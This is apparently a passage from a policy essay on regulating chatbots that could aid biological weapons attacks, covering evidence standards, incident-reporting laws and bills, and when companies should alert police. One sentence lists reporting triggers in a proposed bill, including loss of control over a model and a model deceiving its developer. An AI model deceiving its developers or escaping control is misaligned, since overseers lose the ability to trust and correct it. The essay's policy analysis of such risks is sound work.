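Performance is how well the system does the job compared with the alternatives, including how reliable, cheap and easy to use it is. Trials like the one in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory test this. Good evidence at this stage could justify requiring safeguards or limiting some abilities to approved users, because it shows what people would lose without the system's help. Researchers can't ethically test a real biological attack, so regulators have to accept evidence from safer tasks.

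Observed use is what people do with the system. Companies find it by monitoring accounts, journalists by investigating, and record keepers by comparing incidents. Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking what the users did, who they were and how often they did it. The reports of July 2026 give only a partial answer for ChatGPT, because they don't show how many users were dangerous. This evidence is enough for a regulator to demand an explanation and better safeguards, and probably enough to order the company to switch off a particular feature until the safeguards work.

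Regulators who rely only on predictions can prepare for the wrong danger, and observing how people use a technology can correct such mistakes. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The problem turned out to be criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

But the cases companies detect may not be typical, and Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage. In biology, requiring observed use would mean waiting for somebody to try an attack, which is the same problem that attributable harm has.

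### What developers must report

Reporting misuse is less burdensome than changing a model, so it should require less evidence. Yet several laws require developers to report misuse only after harm has occurred.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death and serious damage to health. A successful attack would probably qualify if the chatbot's instructions helped cause it, but a foiled plot normally would not.

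The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Koessler and colleagues explain that the Act uses a training computation threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose such a risk. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer therefore has to take precautions against biological misuse before anyone is hurt, even though its duty to report an incident usually begins with actual harm. Article 73 also requires incident reports, but for high-risk AI systems, which ordinary chatbots usually are not.

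California's SB 53 has a similar division. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks in advance. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but misuse counts as one only if a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limiting some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm was one of the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty covers only critical safety incidents, so a terrorist who was still gathering materials would probably not trigger it.

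New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law but gives developers less time. The FRONTIER Act would extend a similar system nationwide. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers don't require any harm to have occurred.

The exceptions are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer. None covers a terrorist who simply asks a chatbot for help, so this bill too would require harm in the test case.

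The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead give a developer seven days to report that a model could materially enable or speed up work on a biological weapon by helping people who would otherwise lack the ability. This duty would apply even if nobody had asked the model for such help. Anthropic's precautionary use of CB-1 would make it hard for the company to argue that it had nothing to report.

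The bill also covers near misses, where serious harm was reasonably likely but didn't happen, only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as the user lacking the ability or intent to cause harm. This might cover level 3 advice given to a curious student, but the developer could reply that harm was never likely if the student didn't intend any.

| Law or bill | Status | What makes bioweapon help reportable | Deadline |
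|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | A serious incident, such as a death | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | In force | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill introduced June 2026 | A dangerous capability or a near miss | 7 days, or sooner if there is imminent danger |
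| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 72 hours |

The AI Incident Reporting Act went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is before the same committee, and in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The office of his co-author, Lori Trahan, says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

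To encourage companies to be candid, the AI Incident Reporting Act would stop courts from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments could use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, but not to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting rules. It isn't obvious how an official could make a company fix a dangerous model without regulating it. The victims' families could still sue if they obtained their evidence independently. Companies that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

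This exchange is worth making for capabilities and near misses, because regulators might otherwise never hear about them. It is harder to defend after an attack, when the developer's report may contain the best account of what went wrong.

### When to call the police

A report about a user raises different problems from a report about a model, because it may lead the police to search the home of someone innocent, such as a novelist doing research. A regulator can act on a report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice without knowing anyone's name.

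OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard for contacting the police suits a threat to attack a school tomorrow, but it is a poor fit for biological weapons because an attacker may need months to prepare. The threat can be credible long before it is imminent, and the police have the best chance of stopping the attacker during those months.

A lower standard would require a credible threat of serious violence, whether or not the threat is imminent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff review 1,000 suspicious accounts a year and that five belong to people who will attempt an attack.

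| Standard | Accounts reported | Real plots reported | False alarms | Plots missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible | 20 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Credible and serious | 300 | 4 | 296 | 1 |

The lower standard finds two more plots and produces 278 more false alarms. Few people would accept that if the plots were for fist fights, but many would if they were for attacks that could kill thousands, provided that the police began with discreet checks. Armed raids on 296 innocent people would be harder to justify, because one of the raids could easily end in a death.

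Privacy is also at stake before anyone calls the police, because a company has to monitor conversations to find these accounts. Goldstein and Sastry compare the problem to monitoring on social media and suggest that companies could watch suspicious users more closely than verified ones. Closer monitoring could still discourage people from asking innocent but embarrassing questions. It could also lead a careful terrorist to use an open model on his own computer, where no company would see what he asked.

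The best standard probably depends on the weapon. For ordinary threats, requiring imminence helps prevent overreaction. For a weapon that could cause mass casualties, a company should not need to know the date of the attack before reporting it. A trained employee should read the conversation before the company reports it to a specialist unit that can distinguish a student's question from a plan. A request for a recipe should not trigger a report without some sign of intent. The ChatGPT user who asked about ricin and then named his victims would meet this standard.

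Laws on incident reporting should separate reports about models from reports about users. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to include any known or suspected "threat actor" in their reports, and the Commerce Department could share that information with the police. A rule written to warn officials about models could therefore also require developers to name users, without setting a standard for how dangerous a user must be.

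### Matching the response to the involvement

Regulators should wait for attributable harm before they make a developer pay compensation, because compensation requires a victim and some link between the harm and the developer. They have much less reason to wait before requiring safeguards or reports. A model that can give level 3 advice is dangerous before a terrorist finds it, and the developer can usually discover that capability by testing.

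Most duties could sensibly begin at level 3, because tailored advice may help with the practical work that stops many attackers. A strict rule at level 1 would restrict answers that any search engine provides. Level 2 is harder to decide, and a regulator would need evidence that collecting the material saved the user substantial time or required expertise.

The table applies the five views to biological weapons. Each entry gives the lowest level at which the view would normally support a response. The first three responses don't require an attack, while compensation does. Some entries extend a view beyond the question it was meant to answer. Where extending the view would only be a guess, the entry is "no position".

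| View | Record the event | Require safeguards | Report to a regulator | Make the developer pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any involvement | Level 1 | No position | Level 1, if the report only feeds a record | No position |
| The person who chose it | Level 1, with the terrorist as the one to blame | Level 4; below that, mainly checks by suppliers | Any level, once a user's intent is clear | Not at levels 1 to 3; arguable at 4 and 5 |
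| Added capability | Any level with uplift, usually 3 | Any level with uplift, usually 3 | Any level with uplift, usually 3 | Any level, if the attack would probably have failed without the system |
| Material contribution | Level 2, if the user relied on the answer | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3, if the terrorist used the help |
| Foreseeable misuse | Level 2 | Level 3, at reasonable cost | Level 3, including near misses | Level 3, if a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the deaths |
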